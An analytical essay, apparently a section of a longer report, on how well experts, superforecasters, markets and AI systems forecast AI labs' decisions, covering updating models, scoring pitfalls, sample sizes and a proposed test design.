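LEAP panellists' prior beliefs about AI shifted as events unfolded, without anyone trying to persuade them. The Forecasting Research Institute asked them in summer 2025, and again between 20 April and 11 May 2026, how much AI would matter to society by 2040. They answered on a scale where 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and 10 is comparable to the rise of humans. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares the answers of the 264 experts and superforecasters who took part both times.

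| Average expected level | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The gap between experts and superforecasters fell by about half, from 0.36 to 0.17, as Bayes' rule would lead us to expect when groups with different priors see a lot of the same evidence. Individual changes varied more than these averages suggest, with 15% of panellists rising by more than a full level, 11% falling by more than one, and the other 74% staying within a level of their first answer.

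Nobody can yet tell whether the panel revised its forecasts too little or too much, because the question is about 2040. A well-calibrated group will sometimes raise its forecasts after surprising news. But if the panel raises them in survey after survey, its members should suspect that their forecasts are too low, because a careful forecaster's upward and downward revisions should average about zero.

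On some questions, superforecasters now expect faster AI progress than experts do. Their median date for an AI that completes eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability was 2028, compared with 2030 for experts. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters predicted slower progress than experts on every AI result in the table above. A forecaster who still assumes that superforecasters lean towards slow progress is relying on that older pattern.

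In its introduction to LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute reported no systematic differences between the beliefs of computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists. This suggests that people who work in the AI industry don't, as a group, have a distinctive outlook on AI, although they might still have one on their own employers. None of these LEAP questions was about what a lab would decide.

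### Trust in the labs and suspicion of them

No known published study has measured how much forecasters trust a lab and compared that with how accurately they predict its decisions. There is therefore no good evidence that either trust or suspicion makes forecasts less accurate, though some cases suggest that trust does and others that suspicion does.

Some respondents to the AI Digest survey overestimated labs' reluctance to publish high scores on dangerous abilities, probably because they were suspicious of the labs. But Epoch AI did not compare the accuracy of suspicious and trusting people. Trust would have hurt accuracy more than suspicion for anyone who expected Anthropic to keep its pause commitment through 2026, but hardly anyone published such a forecast.

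These cases also suggest that trust in a lab involves more than one belief. A forecaster could reasonably have expected Anthropic and OpenAI to report test results candidly while doubting that either would stop training for a year. Describing that forecaster as either trusting or cynical would miss the distinction that made the forecasts good.

The adversarial collaboration touched on this subject but did not score it. One worried participant called the leading labs reckless and thought they neglected straightforward safety measures. A sceptic replied, in effect, that AI experts underestimate how many guardrails there will be. Yet the sceptics' own summary of the best arguments for worry included the point that incentives could make developers less cautious. The two sides may have disagreed less about the labs' motives than about whether safeguards would be good enough anyway.

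A proper test would record how much each forecaster trusts each lab to be candid, meet launch dates and keep promises that are hard to keep, before asking about particular decisions. It would also need many decisions, because a worse forecaster can score better on a few by chance. Suppose labs keep 65% of their promises, so that always forecasting an 80% chance that a promise will be kept is a better policy than always forecasting 20%. After five promises, the forecaster who always said 20% would still have the better Brier score about 24% of the time.

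## Limited attention and slow updating

A forecaster with sensible prior beliefs about a lab can still be wrong because they haven't looked at the news since last month. Economists have studied this problem in forecasts of inflation and unemployment, and psychologists have studied it in geopolitical tournaments. Forecasts about labs provide very little evidence on it, though a few price histories allow a rough test.

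### Two models of a slow crowd

Economists have two standard models of why average forecasts lag behind the news. In the sticky-information model, only some people update their forecasts in each period. In the noisy-information model, everyone updates in every period, but only partially, because the information each person receives is imprecise.

Suppose 100 people give a lab a 40% chance of releasing a model by the end of the quarter. The lab then opens a sign-up page, which justifies raising the forecast to 60%. If a quarter of the forecasters notice and update this week, 25 people say 60%, 75 still say 40%, and the average is 45%. Someone who knows that only a quarter have updated can predict from this 5-point rise that the average will rise another 15 points. If a random quarter updates each week and there is no more news, the average will still be only about 55% after five weeks.

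The noisy model can produce the same average. If each person trusts their blurred signal enough to move a quarter of the way, the forecasts scatter around 45%. The two models can still be told apart by their individual forecasts, which in the sticky model form two clumps, at 40% and 60%.

Coibion and Gorodnichenko (2015), in *Information Rigidity and the Expectations Formation Process*, turned this idea into a test that doesn't require knowing what the right forecast was. It regresses the error of the average forecast (the outcome minus the forecast) on the latest revision of that average:

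error = *a* + *b* × revision

If all forecasters absorb all the news immediately, *b* is zero, because the revision doesn't predict the remaining error. If only a share *u* of forecasters update in each period, *b* is (1 − *u*)/*u*. In the example, *u* is a quarter, so *b* is 3, and a 5-point revision predicts a remaining error of 15 points.

Coibion and Gorodnichenko found a positive *b* for professional forecasts of US inflation, and signs of slow updating in many other forecasts. In data from 1968 to 2017, *b* is about 1.5 for inflation three quarters ahead, as if only 40% of forecasters updated each quarter. But from 1984 onwards it is only about 0.3, which is not clearly different from zero. Much of the measured lag may therefore come from the unusual inflation of the 1970s and early 1980s.

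Since 1984, individual professionals who raised their inflation forecasts have tended to raise them too far, while the average forecast has, if anything, moved too little. Both can happen if each forecaster overreacts to news that most of the others haven't seen.

People also change how they forecast. In *Market Participants Neither Commit Predictable Errors nor Conform to REH*, Frydman and Stillwagon (2021) ran the regression separately for 24 professional inflation forecasters and found that the coefficients shifted over time. So even if someone measured how slowly a crowd reacted to OpenAI's news in 2024, when big launches were rare, the result might not apply in late 2026, when the company was launching a model about every four weeks.

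### Medians and recent forecasts

A median can hide slow updating even more than an average can. Suppose 100 people all start at 40% and move to 60% when they update. The median is still 40% after the first week, when 25 of them have updated, and after the second, when 44 have. In the third week, the number who have updated passes 50, and the median jumps to 60%. Someone watching only the median would think the news had arrived that week.

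Real crowds rarely start out unanimous, so their medians move more smoothly. If the first forecasts were spread evenly between 30% and 50%, and each person who updated added 20 points, the median would rise to about 43% in the first week and the average to 45%.

Giving more weight to recent forecasts, as Metaculus does, speeds this up. If each of the 25 new forecasts counts four times as much as an old one, the weighted average is 51% and the weighted median is 60% after the first week. But if those 25 people were reacting to a false rumour, weighting also increases the rumour's effect. Weighting doesn't remove old forecasts entirely either, as the last Metaculus forecast for GPT-5 showed.

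Giving newer forecasts more weight doesn't help in the noisy model, because every forecast is new. It is better to extrapolate the revision by adding three times the 5-point rise to the 45% forecast, which gives 60%. Extremizing would make this forecast worse, because it pushes forecasts away from 50% and so would move the 45% back towards 40%.

### When a steady drift is rational

On a question with a deadline, correct updating can produce a long run of revisions in the same direction, which looks like slow updating. Suppose a lab has a 10% chance of launching a model each month. The chance of a launch within the year starts at 72% and should fall after each month without one, to 69%, 65%, 61% and then 57%. Each fall was predictable if no launch came, but each month there was also a 10% chance of a launch that would have raised the forecast to 100%, and this exactly balances the expected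 fall.

A fair test therefore has to include questions where the launch happened as well as those where it didn't, because a sample with no launches would make even a perfectly rational crowd appear to update too slowly.

### Testing for too much movement

Forecasters can also change their minds too much. *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) gives a test for this that requires only the forecasts and the outcome. Movement is the sum of the squared changes in probability. Uncertainty is *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.25 at 50% and zero once the answer is known. For a rational forecaster, expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty.

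To prove this, note that if a forecast moves from *p* to *q*, the squared movement minus the fall in uncertainty equals (2*p* − 1)(*p* − *q*). A rational forecaster can't expect the next revision to be upward or downward on average, so the expected value of *p* − *q* is zero, and so is the expected value of the whole expression.

Someone forecasting whether two tosses of a fair coin will both be heads starts at 25%, where uncertainty is 3/16. If the first toss is tails, the forecast drops to 0% and movement is 1/16. If it is heads, the forecast rises to 50% and then goes to either 0% or 100%, for a total movement of 5/16. Average movement is therefore 3/16, the same as the initial uncertainty.

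Forecasts that move too much suggest that people overreact to news or neglect base rates, while forecasts that move too little suggest that they underreact or cling to their first opinion. A calibration check can miss both problems. For example, someone who remembers only the latest news may be perfectly calibrated even though their forecast changes wildly from week to week.

Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to 3,408 people who forecast 291 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. Their forecasts moved 20% more than the fall in uncertainty justified. The excess seems to be a lasting habit. Among people who made more forecasts than average, excess movement in the first half of a year had a correlation of 0.71 with excess movement in the second half. Sports betting prices on the exchange Betfair moved only about 5% too much, and about 1% too much once the researchers removed very small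 trades. Trading may cancel out much of individuals' overreaction.

The strength of new evidence may explain why people sometimes update too much and sometimes too little. In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) found in an experiment and in market data that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence. If forecasters of labs do the same, they will update too much on an executive's cryptic post and too little on a formal filing to investors. No known study has tested this with forecasters of labs.

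### A rough test on three launches

The published prices for three launch contracts in 2026 illustrate how the movement test would work. The last price in each row is the settlement.

| Contract | Prices | Movement | Uncertainty at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 announced by 23 April (Polymarket) | 64%, 93%, 100% | 0.09 | 0.23 |
| A model called Mythos released before July (Kalshi) | 21%, 27%, 38%, 42%, 60%, 74%, 3%, 0% | 0.57 | 0.17 |
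| A model called GPT-6 released before October (Kalshi) | 19%, 80%, 88%, 100% | 0.39 | 0.15 |
| Total | | **1.06** | **0.55** |

Prices moved almost twice as much as they should on average, but there is far too little data to show that traders overreacted. Augenblick and Rabin advise against using their average test when total movement is below 3. The Mythos contract isn't very surprising on its own. Movement can't be negative, so if it averages 0.17, it can reach that contract's 0.57 up to 29% of the time. Most of the contract's movement came from a single fall of 71 points, when Anthropic named its public model Fable. Traders had misjudged the name, which is a different mistake from overreacting to news about the launch.

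The choice of contracts also exaggerates the result, because journalists are more likely to report prices that have just jumped. A proper test would use the complete price history of every launch contract that opened in a given period. The exchanges hold that data, but there is no known published test that uses it.

### Small and frequent updates

The best evidence on how often to update comes from the four-year geopolitical tournament that produced the first superforecasters. *Small steps to accuracy* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2020) analysed more than 400,000 forecasts on almost 500 questions. It measured how often people changed a forecast, how large the changes were, and how often people re-entered the same number. For example, someone who enters 25%, 25%, 45% and then 9% has an average change of 28 points, and one of their four entries, the repeated 25%, is a confirmation.

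The most accurate forecasters made frequent, small changes. Less skilled forecasters tended to confirm their first judgement or to make rare, large changes. Frequent updating and small updates were signs of different strengths. People who updated often knew more, were more open-minded, looked at more information and became more accurate while a question was open. People who updated in small steps scored higher on tests of abstract reasoning, and their advantage came from better first forecasts, which needed less correction.

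This evidence overlaps with Augenblick and Rabin's, since both studies drew on the same tournament. The two results are consistent, because if most people update too much, those who make smaller updates should do better. But someone who starts with a poor forecast won't improve it by refusing to make large changes. Atanasov and colleagues found that part of the benefit of training in probability came through smaller updates, which suggests that people can learn to make them.

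A single piece of news may also justify a larger update in forecasts about labs than in forecasts about geopolitics. If a lab announces a launch for tomorrow, a forecast should jump from 20% to nearly 100% at once. Small updates work well during the weeks of rumours beforehand.

How much infrequent checking worsens a forecaster's score depends mostly on the size of the news. Each day a forecast is out of date, its expected Brier score is higher by the square of its distance from the right forecast. Suppose a question runs for 90 days, its Brier score is averaged over all of them, and a forecaster checks once a month, so that news goes unnoticed for 15 days on average. If the news justified moving from 40% to 60%, the delay adds 0.007 to the expected score. If it justified moving from 20% to 95%, the delay adds 0.094. A forecaster with little time could therefore ignore most gossip and set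 an alert for official announcements.

### Little time and old figures

Murphy and colleagues report that LEAP's experts spend a median of 44 minutes on each survey. That is about eight minutes per question, including the time to write an explanation, which is enough to adjust a figure the survey supplies but seldom enough to check it.

One of those figures was out of date. The institute asked panellists what share of US work hours would be assisted by generative AI by 2030, and gave them a starting figure of 2% from an early version of an economics paper. A later version put the share between 1.6% and 6.6%, and the institute now uses the midpoint, 4.1%. The median expert had forecast 18%. An expert who reached this by assuming ninefold growth would have said 37% with the newer figure, while one who had added 16 percentage points would have said about 20%. The effect of the old figure therefore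 depends on how experts used it, which their forecasts alone don't show.

The AI Digest survey had a similar problem with its question on labs' revenue. The median forecast was $16 billion, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion. The starting figure of $4.7 billion included an OpenAI number from August 2024, several months before the survey. Epoch AI later estimated the total at the end of 2024 to be about $6.4 billion.

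The old revenue figure explains only part of the gap between the forecast and the outcome. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, and tripling the newer figure of $6.4 billion gives $19.2 billion. The median forecast was 3.4 times the figure they were given, and the same growth from $6.4 billion would have given about $22 billion. A current figure would therefore have closed between a fifth and two-fifths of the gap. The rest is due to revenue growing about 4.8-fold in a year, which hardly anyone expected.

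Outdated figures don't always make forecasts worse. AI Digest also updated its figures for SWE-Bench Verified, the software test, several weeks after the survey opened, and some forecasters had reasoned from a best score of 55% when the true best was already about 72%. This probably lowered the median forecast, which was still too high, so the outdated figure seems to have partly offset another error.

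None of these questions was about a lab's decision, but questions about lab decisions need the same kind of background, such as the date of the last launch or the number of past restricted releases. In 2026 those facts could go out of date within weeks.

### Whether AI forecasters do better

An AI system can read a great deal in the eight minutes that a LEAP expert spends on a question. Astral Codex Ten describes asking FutureSearch's system whether a new project would halve the rate of colds in the US by 2040. The system answered 7% and cited 212 sources, in a run that took five minutes and cost $8. A human superforecaster gave 5% to 10%. An AI system can also repeat its forecasts every morning on hundreds of questions, which no panel of people would agree to do.

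The July 2026 ForecastBench results showed rough parity between the top AI systems and superforecasters. The best system was from the start-up Cassi AI. The Forecasting Research Institute tested whether it and the superforecasters were equally accurate and calculated a p-value of 0.41, which is almost no evidence that either was better. For systems from xAI and Google DeepMind, the p-values were between 0.14 and 0.16. Cassi's system was also the first AI to rank above the superforecasters' median on questions taken from prediction markets and forecasting sites. As recently as April, superforecasters had led the nearest AI on those questions by 80.3 to 75.8 on the Brier Index, according to Good Judgment.

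People stayed ahead of AI for longer in Metaculus's comparisons. In four quarterly contests between mid-2024 and mid-2025, a team of its Pro Forecasters beat a team of the best AI systems every time, and the margin was statistically significant in three of the four. In May 2026 the professionals still led every individual AI on its leaderboard. But that leaderboard mostly tests general-purpose models without the extra software that specialist companies build around them. Astral Codex Ten estimated that the best specialist systems were at about 31 points in July, compared with 36 for the professionals, and would match them in roughly six months.

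The two sets of results differ partly because the tests measure different things. Metaculus's professionals and AI systems answered the same new questions in the same period, so their comparison is cleaner. ForecastBench relies on superforecasters' answers from 2024. Good Judgment complains that those superforecasters had many questions, little time and no teams. ForecastBench also uses only yes-or-no questions, and half of its score comes from data series such as share prices, where patiently studying past figures helps most. The institute planned to collect new answers from superforecasters in autumn 2026.

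Newer results favour AI. In July, Metaculus users gave a 15% chance that an AI would win the summer Metaculus Cup, and one won in September, giving that forecast a squared error of 0.72. A contest of about fifty questions involves a lot of luck, though, and the AI that came third in the spring was fortieth partway through the summer. Still, the win and the steady gains on both leaderboards make it likely that the best AI systems are now at least close to the best people at forecasting general questions. Nobody has published a comparison of AI and human forecasts of labs' decisions.

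It is also unclear how much of the improvement comes from better attention. In Metaculus's autumn 2025 tournament for AI systems, the winners' systems made about 28 model calls per question, compared with 7 for the others, which suggests that extra work helps. But the choice of model also mattered a lot. As Good Judgment points out, ForecastBench doesn't measure the value of updating a forecast as news arrives, which is where a system that can run continuously should have its biggest advantage. Researchers could test this by running the same AI on the same launch questions monthly and daily, then comparing the scores.

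An AI system's training data stops at some date, so without a good search the system may miss the latest launch. Developers have also found systems that treat open questions as settled and give near-certain answers.

Constant attention should help most when people overlook public evidence. The name "claude-fable-5" was visible in model listings while Kalshi traders were still bidding up the Mythos contract, and a system that checked those listings every hour could have raised doubts about the contract early. It would have helped less with GPT-6's name, which the public evidence did not settle.

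## How far the record can show who is accurate

The sceptics are right that nobody has measured skill at forecasting labs' decisions well enough to rank the forecasters. Better questions would help, but only if there were many more of them than anyone has asked so far.

### When a lab removes the question

The median respondent to AI Digest's survey gave a 40% chance that OpenAI would raise its persuasion rating from medium to high in 2025. Epoch AI lists no outcome because OpenAI dropped the category. The medians for the other three ratings had an average Brier score of 0.2575. Including persuasion, the average would have been 0.233 if OpenAI had not raised the rating and 0.283 if it had. Always answering 50% scores 0.25, so the missing outcome would have decided whether the medians beat that baseline.

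Metaculus voids about 8% of its questions, according to *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026). The voided questions may be the most revealing ones, because a lab has the most reason to rewrite a category when that category is about to become burdensome. Losing them could therefore bias the record as well as shrink the sample. For example, someone who foresaw that OpenAI would drop persuasion got no credit for the correct prediction.

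### Promises too vague to score

A LessWrong writer wanted to ask whether labs would break the promises in their safety frameworks, partly to learn which ways of thinking best predicted the answer, but many of the promises were too vague to judge. Google DeepMind described safeguards that "may" be applied. OpenAI said it would "focus our efforts as a company" on the safety problems if a model became critical, but that could mean almost anything. Anthropic promised security that would make theft by non-state attackers "unlikely", but the writer couldn't tell whether that meant a chance below 50%, or who would judge it.

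The writer tried two ways around this. One was to ask whether the trust that appoints some of Anthropic's directors would fill every seat it could by the end of 2025, with two experts in AI safety or security on the board. This would be easier to check because the answer would be public, but it would be weak evidence of whether Anthropic keeps its promises.

The other approach was to keep the original subject and define every term. The question became whether, if a leading lab built a model that met OpenAI's critical threshold for weapons, at least one such lab would go back on a commitment by the end of 2027. Judges had to read each commitment in the company's favour. Anthropic would have broken its security promise only if credible reports showed that its leaders thought theft was "not unlikely" and the company then did nothing about it. Outsiders could rarely establish that, so almost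 every answer would be no. If all forecasters put the probability at 3%, their answers can't show who forecasts best.

The definitions also counted formally weakening a commitment as going back on it. Under that rule, Anthropic's February 2026 revision would count, even though it violated no policy, if a lab had also built a model that met the weapons threshold. Two careful question writers could therefore give the same forecaster opposite results.

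### How wording changes the forecast

The best evidence on how question wording affects forecasts comes from forecasts of AI capabilities. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* surveyed 2,778 AI scientists about when machines would reach various milestones. Half named the year by which a milestone had a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of being feasible. The others gave its probability by fixed dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years away. For machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people, the first group's answers implied a 50% chance within 17 years, and the second group's within 34. The researchers don't know which format is more accurate, so they weighted the two equally.

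Asking about occupations instead of tasks made an even bigger difference. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task by 2047, but every occupation only by 2116. Wording may not explain all of the 69-year gap. Only the task question included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption, and the occupation question followed questions about particular jobs, such as surgeon.

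Forecasts about labs come in both formats. LEAP's panellists named the years by which a government restriction had a 25%, 50% or 75% chance of happening, while Kalshi's traders bet on fixed dates. Comparing the two groups' accuracy therefore also means comparing the formats. The effect of format may be much smaller for a launch next month than for a milestone decades away, but nobody has tested this.

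LEAP's reporting error also began with the wording of a question. The Forecasting Research Institute first reported that the average expert gave a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. Panellists had actually estimated what percentage of LEAP's members would, in 2030, choose "rapid" rather than "slow" or "moderate" as the best description of progress. The blogger titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, credits Yarrow Bouchard with catching the mistake.

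In a version of titotal's example, an expert gives rapid progress a 23% chance. She expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20% to choose it if it doesn't. The institute scored this question by squared error, so her best answer is the average, 0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20%, or about 36%. That is about 13 percentage points above the chance she gives rapid progress. If the institute had scored by absolute error, her best answer would have been 20%.

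Few panellists are likely to have worked this out in the middle of a long survey. One superforecaster admitted he had given his probability of rapid progress instead, and others may have done the same, so the 23% is hard to interpret even when labelled correctly. Bouchard also thought the "slow" scenario was too ambitious to be a neutral starting point, since it had household robots loading dishwashers by 2030.

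Ezra Karger, who works at the institute, replied that the error had no large effect on the report's findings, and titotal agreed that one question out of 18 did not invalidate the rest. The institute also had a good reason to ask about the panel's votes, since people in 2030 may disagree about whether progress was rapid, but anyone can count votes. Questions about whether a lab kept its word will need judges for the same reason. titotal suggests asking forecasters for both their own belief and a prediction of the vote, and scoring only the prediction.

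### Who chooses the questions

People mostly write forecasting questions about events already in the news, so the questions cover launches better than obscure security deadlines. Bosse and colleagues at FutureSearch used AI to write 1,499 questions from news articles and company forecasts. About 29% resolved yes, close to Metaculus's usual 30%. When 30% of questions resolve yes, someone who knows nothing about the subjects can answer 30% every time and expect a Brier score of 0.21, which is better than the 0.25 they would get by always answering 50%.

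A forecaster can also score well on a set of questions by following a single rule of thumb. On questions about whether a large institution would carry out an announced plan within three months, the answer was almost always no. Anyone who always predicted delay would have looked like an expert on all of those institutions, but would have done badly on OpenAI's launches in autumn 2026.

A no often means only that nobody reported a yes. Everyone would hear about a public launch, but a lab could quietly relax an internal safeguard and the question would still resolve no. Outcomes are also sometimes recorded wrongly by mistake. FutureSearch's automated system for deciding outcomes got about 5% of them wrong. At that rate, a forecaster who is always certain and always right has the same expected score, 0.05, as one who puts only 90% on the right answer, so their expected scores don't show which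 is more accurate.

Forecasters are also hard to compare because they choose which questions to answer. *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text* (2020) corrects for this by comparing each score with the average on the same question. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) also corrects for timing, by comparing each forecast with the crowd's median when the forecast was made. One person might say 95% the day before a launch, when the crowd is at 93%, and another 60% three months earlier, when the crowd is at 30%. The late forecaster has the better raw score, 0.0025 against 0.16, but beat the crowd by only 0.002, while the early forecaster beat it by 0.33.

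### How many questions are enough

Even with perfect questions, luck takes a long time to average out. Suppose that one forecaster's true average Brier score is 0.03 better than another's, and that the difference between them varies across questions with a standard deviation of 0.15. To have an 80% chance of detecting the gap at the usual 5% significance level, a researcher needs

*n* = ((1.96 + 0.84) × 0.15 / 0.03)² = 14² = 196 questions.

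The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. With 100 questions, the researcher would find the gap only about half the time. Metaculus Journal's *Comparing two forecasters in an ideal world* reports a similar result from a simulation, in which 100 questions revealed a fairly large difference in skill less than half the time. In a 50-question contest, a forecaster who was off by 6.5 percentage points on average beat a perfect one about 24% of the time.

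These figures assume that the questions are independent, but questions about labs tend to come in groups. A single launch can settle questions about its date, its name, who gets access and whether the lab declares a threshold, just as one launch decided all eight of Kalshi's Mythos contracts. If questions come in groups of five, and the score differences within a group have a correlation of 0.5, the researcher needs 1 + (5 − 1) × 0.5 = 3 times as many questions, or 588. *ForecastBench* (2024) acknowledges in its statistical notes that its tests treat every question as independent, which could make the results look more certain than they are, although its wide range of subjects reduces the problem.

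The gap of 0.03 is also a generous assumption. Niall MacKay's *Who has the best probabilities?* (2025) shows that if two people's forecasts typically differ by *g*, the standard deviation of their score difference on one question is at most *g*. If one of them always gives the true probability, the other's expected score is worse by *g*². For events with a true chance near 50%, about (2.8/*g*)² questions are therefore needed.

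| Typical error of the worse forecaster | Expected gap in Brier score | Independent questions | Questions in groups of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 0.04 | 196 | 588 |
| 15 points | 0.0225 | 348 | 1,045 |
| 10 points | 0.01 | 784 | 2,352 |
| 5 points | 0.0025 | 3,136 | 9,408 |

This roughly agrees with FutureSearch's *Evaluating AI Forecasting At Scale*, which estimates that it takes more than 1,000 hard questions to tell a good forecaster from a great one. MacKay won his department's contest on the 64 matches of the 2010 World Cup by a margin of 0.002, and concluded that he had probably been lucky.

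### Bias, information and noise

A Brier score doesn't show why someone was wrong. *Bias, Information, Noise* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021) splits forecasting error into three parts. Bias is a consistent tendency to forecast too high or too low. Information is how much of the relevant evidence a forecaster has used. Noise is variation in the forecasts that has nothing to do with the outcome.

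The coin-toss example also works for a model launch. Suppose a lab will release a model by June only if the model passes a safety test and the board then approves the release, and each step has a 50% chance. The chance of a release by June is 25%.

| Forecaster | Forecast | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Knows only the odds | 25% | 0.188 |
| Has seen the test result (information) | 0% or 50% | 0.125 |
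| Thinks each step has a 60% chance (bias) | 36% | 0.200 |
| Confuses this test with another model's (noise) | 0% or 50% at random | 0.250 |

In the full model, an event happens if a hidden quantity *Z* is above zero, where *Z* follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Each forecaster forms an impression *F* of *Z*. Bias is the average of *F* minus the average of *Z*. Information is the covariance of *F* and *Z*, which runs from 0 for someone who knows nothing to 1 for someone who knows everything. Noise is the rest of the variance in *F*. The forecaster reports the probability Φ(*F* / √(1 − information)), where Φ(*x*) is the area under the standard bell curve to the left of *x*. The model assumes that forecasters don't know their own bias and noise, because otherwise they would correct for them and there would be none left to measure.

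Satopää and colleagues applied this to geopolitical forecasts from 2011 to 2015. They compared superforecasters with untrained individuals on the same 140 questions, using forecasts from 30 days before each outcome.

| | Untrained individuals | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Bias | 0.36 | −0.09 |
| Information | 0.32 | 0.60 |
| Noise | 1.02 | 0.28 |
| Brier score | 0.19 | 0.08 |

In the model, about half of the superforecasters' advantage came from less noise, a third from less bias and a sixth from more information. This suggests that they did better mainly by being consistent, and less by noticing clues that others missed. But the noise term may include systematic errors that the model doesn't describe. The result also might not hold for forecasts about labs, because an employee may simply know a launch date.

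The model would be most useful for studying insiders. In the launch example, an employee who has seen the test result might be too optimistic about the board, giving approval an 85% chance instead of 50%. Her expected Brier score would be 0.186, almost the same as the 0.188 of an outsider who knows only the odds. The model would show that she has valuable information and a correctable bias, whereas comparing Brier scores alone would make inside access look worthless. A reader who used the model could lower her forecasts and do better than either of them.

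Averaging could also explain why a crowd of outsiders matches a few insiders. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues found in *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* that simple averaging works almost entirely by removing noise, while prediction markets also reduce bias and draw out more information. A fair test should therefore compare individual insiders with individual outsiders, and averages with averages.

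The model needs a lot of data. Both groups must answer the same yes-or-no questions the same length of time before the outcome, and the events should be mostly unrelated. The published comparisons used 87 to 191 questions, with a median of 52 to 116 people per group on each question. LEAP's first three surveys had only 20 people from five leading AI companies. The model also treats everyone in a group as interchangeable, but an OpenAI engineer and an Anthropic engineer are not interchangeable when the question is about Anthropic.

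### A design for a fair test

A workable test could cover OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind for two years. If it asked two questions about each decision instead of five, it would need 294 questions rather than 588 to detect a gap of 0.03. Those questions would cover 147 decisions, or about two a month from each lab. At the roughly eight minutes that LEAP's experts spend on a question, each forecaster would need about 39 hours in total.

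Each lab would let 50 employees take part, excluding anyone who makes the decisions. They would count as insiders on questions about their own lab and as informed outsiders on questions about the other two. Comparing the same people's forecasts with and without inside access would separate the value of that access from their forecasting skill. Fifty superforecasters and 50 domain experts with no ties to the labs would answer the same questions on the same day, 30 days before each deadline. Participants could not choose which questions to answer, and the organisers would keep all forecasts sealed until the outcome so that employees couldn't leak a launch through their answers.

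The organisers would fix the types of question at the start: public releases, restricted releases, threshold declarations, framework revisions and promised reports. They would write questions of each type every month, whether or not the subject was in the news, and drop any that a separate pilot group put below 10% or above 90%. They would specify which model names count and treat the removal of a category as a separate outcome. On questions that need judgement, forecasters would estimate both the probability that the answer is yes and the probability that three independent judges would say yes. Each lab would give an outside evaluator dated records of private decisions, such as keeping a model for staff, and the evaluator would settle questions about those decisions a year later.

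Payment should rise in proportion to accuracy, with no large prize for first place. Satopää and colleagues found that superforecasters became more biased than ordinary teams in roughly the last ten days before an outcome, and suspected the superforecasters were pushing their forecasts to 0% in order to win.

The organisers should also name the main comparison in advance, because five groups can be paired in ten ways and one pair may well differ by luck. The natural choice is to compare employees forecasting their own lab with superforecasters. With 294 questions, the margin of error on the difference in their Brier scores would be about ±0.021, so a result near zero would rule out a gap of 0.03 in either direction.
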